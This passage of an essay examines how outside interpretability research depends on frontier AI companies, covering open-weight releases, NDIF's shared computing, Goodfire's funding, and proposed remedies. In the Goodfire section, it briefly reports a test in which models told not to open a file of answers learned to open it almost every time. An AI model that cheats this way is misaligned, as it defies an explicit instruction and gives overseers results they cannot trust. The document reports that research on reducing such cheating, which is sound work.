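Open-weight models also come mostly from companies, which can stop releasing them. Many interpretability researchers use Meta's open-weight Llama models. In April 2026 Meta released a successor, Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through Meta's own service. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights. Outside researchers had no say in whether Meta released the weights of either model.

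Some companies publish the weights of some models and withhold those of others. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, then released GPT-5 two days later without publishing its weights. GPT-5 scores about nine points higher than gpt-oss-120b on Epoch AI's index, slightly more than the average gap between open and closed models. The Chinese company Alibaba published the weights of one large Qwen3 model in July 2025 but sold access to Qwen3-Max without publishing its weights. Two of the strongest open models on the index, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, come from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. Researchers who rely on these models depend less on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but they still depend on companies.

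A company can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. David Bau, the Northeastern University researcher who defended curiosity-driven interpretability, calls this a danger in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024). His example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people used to make sexual images of children after its developer had released the weights. But the same permanence makes open models dependable for interpretability research. If every company stopped publishing weights, researchers could keep studying the existing models for decades.

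Those models would soon be old. Without new releases, a gap of 4 months today would grow to 16 months after one year and 28 months after two, which is back in the range Olah gave in 2021.

### A shared machine for open models

Studying a large model takes hardware and engineering skill as well as the weights. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An expensive research GPU holds 80 gigabytes, so a laboratory needs at least 11 of them just to load the model, and someone who knows how to make them work together.

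The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Bau directs, deals with this by running large open models that many researchers can share. With its software, NNsight, a researcher can write a few lines of code on an ordinary computer to specify which part of the model to read or change. NNsight turns the code into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF's server, where the model is already loaded. The server inserts the operations between the model's steps, runs the model, and returns only the results the researcher asked to keep.

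Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example in which three lines of code strongly activate three neurons in a smaller Llama model. This reverses the meaning of the model's output, for instance from "truth" to "lie". A student could run the same experiment on a much larger model without owning a GPU.

This is close to the shared facility Olah had in mind when he compared AI with astronomy, but it is tiny. NDIF lists nine people: Bau, four other professors, three software engineers and an outreach manager. The chips belong to a computing centre at the University of Illinois. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the project, and Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* puts the grant at $9 million. The government had formally committed $6.19 million of it by August 2025, according to *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large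 Language Models* in HigherGov's database of public awards.

NDIF's $9 million award would pay four interpretability scientists for four years at the top salary Anthropic advertised in January 2026, with nothing left for chips. The award ends on 30 April 2028, so a student who starts a PhD now can't count on NDIF still running when they finish.

If Anthropic closed its interpretability team, NDIF would carry on as before, because it needs neither Anthropic's money nor its models. It does need companies to keep publishing weights. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* advertises models including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Jetstream2, a public cloud for academics, is in the same position, and its *Inference Service Overview* lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Muse Glimmer among the models it runs. Public money has paid for the computing at both, and companies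 have supplied most of the models.

NDIF also offers GPT-J, a 2021 model from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. An organisation outside the big companies can therefore train a model and give it away, but GPT-J has only about 6 billion parameters and is not a substitute for Claude.

Universities would also keep training people. In spring 2026, Northeastern University ran a course in which each team had a PhD student from outside computer science, several computer science students and a mentor from Bau's laboratory (Northeastern University, 2026). Each team studied how language models represent a concept from the PhD student's subject and aimed to produce a publishable paper. Few company teams would have a reason to run such a course. The course doesn't depend on any of the three companies staying interested in interpretability, though it can't replace a year spent working on Claude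 with the people who train it.

### Goodfire's money and where it comes from

Outside the three companies, the group best placed to hire Anthropic's researchers is Goodfire, which is also a company. It raised $7 million in August 2024, $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026. The total, $207 million, is about 23 times NDIF's grant. The last round alone would cover Anthropic's top advertised salary for nearly ten years for 27 people, the number who wrote the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goodfire couldn't spend the money that way because it has its own staff and computing to pay for. Still, if a frontier company closed its interpretability team, investors would probably pay for some of its researchers to continue their work.

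Much of Goodfire's expertise came from the frontier companies. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, according to Goodfire's announcement of its first funding round. Cammarata came from OpenAI. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* recounts that he had left interpretability pessimistic about its future. He later returned to it at Goodfire. One of the models he went back to was GPT-2 XL, which he had studied at OpenAI in 2023. He could study it again because OpenAI had published it. If his earlier work had been on an unreleased model, he would have had to start again with another one.

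Some of Goodfire's money also came from Anthropic, which *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names among the investors. Amodei said in Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* that Anthropic considered mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced the 2026 round, doesn't name Anthropic as an investor, but its list is incomplete. Goodfire has many other backers and would survive if Anthropic stopped investing.

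Goodfire's reliance on the companies for models is more serious. In November 2026 it published a way of using probes during training to reward a model for reaching the right answer in the right way. In one test, models solving maths puzzles were told not to open a file containing the answers. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time. Goodfire says its technique sharply reduces this kind of cheating, but Booth reports that it had tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Goodfire expects concepts to be easier to read in larger models, but it needs a company such as OpenAI to give it access to frontier models to test whether that is true of them.

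Relying on a company's published tools is a weaker form of dependence, because users can keep the tools. When Goodfire set out to reproduce Anthropic's circuit tracing on OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, its researchers wrote their own version of the main algorithms and displayed the results with code that Anthropic had released.

The method partly worked, finding features that favoured large numbers and others that seemed to represent whether a number was odd or even. But earlier researchers had found neurons that favoured different numbers depending on the starting year, and some of the new features didn't do this. One of them favoured 62 even when the war had started in 1790. The replication shows that outsiders can take over a method without its inventors. But if Anthropic's team closed, outsiders would have to work out for themselves whether such a discrepancy came from the method or from their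 version of it.

Transluce is independent, but the access it gained to OpenAI's systems in November 2026 depends on OpenAI's consent. Neuronpedia would keep working if Google DeepMind stopped training autoencoders, though it would have fewer new ones worth exploring until somebody else paid to train them.

### Independent groups change course too

A group that is independent of the frontier companies can still abandon interpretability. Redwood Research, a non-profit that did early work on circuits, later turned to other kinds of safety research. Apollo Research, also independent, compiled the open-problems review by Sharkey and colleagues in January 2025. Some of Apollo's interpretability researchers have since moved elsewhere, and Apollo was known for evaluating models when OpenAI signed its access agreement with the organisation in November 2026.

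Goodfire still works on interpretability but has changed how it applies it. In 2024 it offered developers a way to debug and edit their models. By 2026 its emphasis had moved to the design of models during training and to scientific discovery. It was working with the Mayo Clinic, for example, and had looked inside a biological model to identify possible markers of Alzheimer's disease. Customers may want these things more than a complete account of how a language model works. Goodfire says it still invests in basic research, but its investors, who valued the company at $1.25 billion, expect a return.

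A funder couldn't secure ten years of work on reverse-engineering one model just by choosing a non-profit or a start-up. Independent groups respond to disappointing results, as company teams do, and they are often so small that a few departures can end a line of work.

Microsoft closed its Silicon Valley research laboratory in 2014. A computer scientist who leaves an ordinary corporate laboratory like that one can continue work on the same theorem or algorithm at a university, and can rebuild much of the software from published papers. If closing Anthropic's team had similar effects, the field would lose some time and some good working relationships, but most of the research would continue.

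The comparison holds for toy models, theory and work on open weights, but not for the work that made Anthropic's team distinctive. A researcher who leaves Anthropic can remember how circuit tracing works but can't look inside the next Claude. A year between jobs also matters more than it would for someone proving theorems, because the models change quickly. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Opus in under five months.

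### What each remedy would secure

People who want the field to depend less on companies have proposed several remedies, which protect against different losses.

| Remedy | What it would secure | What would still depend on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing | Experiments on open models too large for one university | New open models to run |
| Long grants | Years of work on one question | Models, and salaries high enough to compete |
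| Outside access to closed models | Research on the systems people actually use | Consent, unless a contract or law compels it |
| Published tools | Methods that already exist | Improvements made inside the companies |

Public computing is the easiest to arrange, because governments already buy supercomputers. In *AI Action Plan RFI*, Bau asked the US government to have the NSF and the energy and defence departments build computing capacity specifically for interpretability. He also asked for sustained funding for projects such as NDIF, and for a working group on interpretability standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Bau directs NDIF, so he has an interest in the request. But NDIF's current grant is small enough that a government could easily afford to multiply it several times.

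Long grants would help most with the slow reverse engineering that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's teams have dropped. The recipients may still decide the work is hopeless, and a sensible funder would let them stop. A ten-year grant would at least mean that they stopped for scientific reasons and not because the money had run out.

Only outside access to closed models would replace what stops on the first day of a closure. Bau proposes that a neutral host run a company's model through NNsight, so that researchers could read and change its internal activity without ever holding the parameters. The obvious objection is theft. His answer is to limit how much data can leave the host. If a model takes up $S$ gigabytes and the host allows all its users together to download $B$ gigabytes a day, copying the whole model takes at least

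$$T=\frac{S}{B}$$

days. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need the entire allowance of every user for 200 days, and the host would have a good chance of noticing. Most experiments need very little data back, so the limit wouldn't trouble honest researchers much.

This is clever, but it deals only with the theft of parameters. Researchers who can see everything a model does might also learn how the company built it, and the company would have to trust the host's staff and security. OpenAI's agreements with Goodfire and the three evaluators show that a company will sometimes give outsiders access on its own terms. For such access to protect the field if a company changed its mind, it would have to last for a fixed number of years, survive the closure of the company's own interpretability team,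 and allow the researchers to publish what they find.

Published tools cost the least and have already proved useful, as Goodfire's replication shows. More research could continue if companies released trained autoencoders and probes along with the code, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope, because outsiders lack the computing power to train them. This would only work for open models, though, because an autoencoder trained on Claude is useless to anyone who can't record Claude's internal activity.

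### If AI agents do the research

AI systems are starting to do some of this work. Cammarata used modern AI tools when he returned to GPT-2 XL, according to Hindustan Times. If agents can also write the software that spreads a huge model over many GPUs, universities will need fewer of the engineers they can't afford. Losing a company's team would then matter less, because a few researchers with good agents could do what once took 27 people.

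Researchers who use agents would still depend on the companies that own them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote nearly all the code for *How far behind are open models* and made the first judgements about which results to include, though the human researchers overruled some of them. The study therefore relied on a closed model to examine how well people could manage without closed models. That was a sensible choice, and Anthropic would presumably keep selling Claude even if it closed its interpretability team, but it would still set the price and decide what customers may use Claude for.

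Researchers could use agents built on open models instead. Both their agents and the models they study would then be 4 to 10 months behind. A company's own researchers can use its newest model before release and run thousands of copies of it to study its internals. Nanda expects computing power to limit research once AI supplies the labour, and the frontier companies have far more computing power than any university.

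If outsiders use Claude to check an explanation of Claude, the checker may share the blind spots of the model it is checking. They can reduce this risk by repeating the analysis with agents from a different developer, or with an open model whose internals they can inspect. Using more agents wouldn't give them access to Claude's parameters, since an agent working for a university has no more access than the university does.
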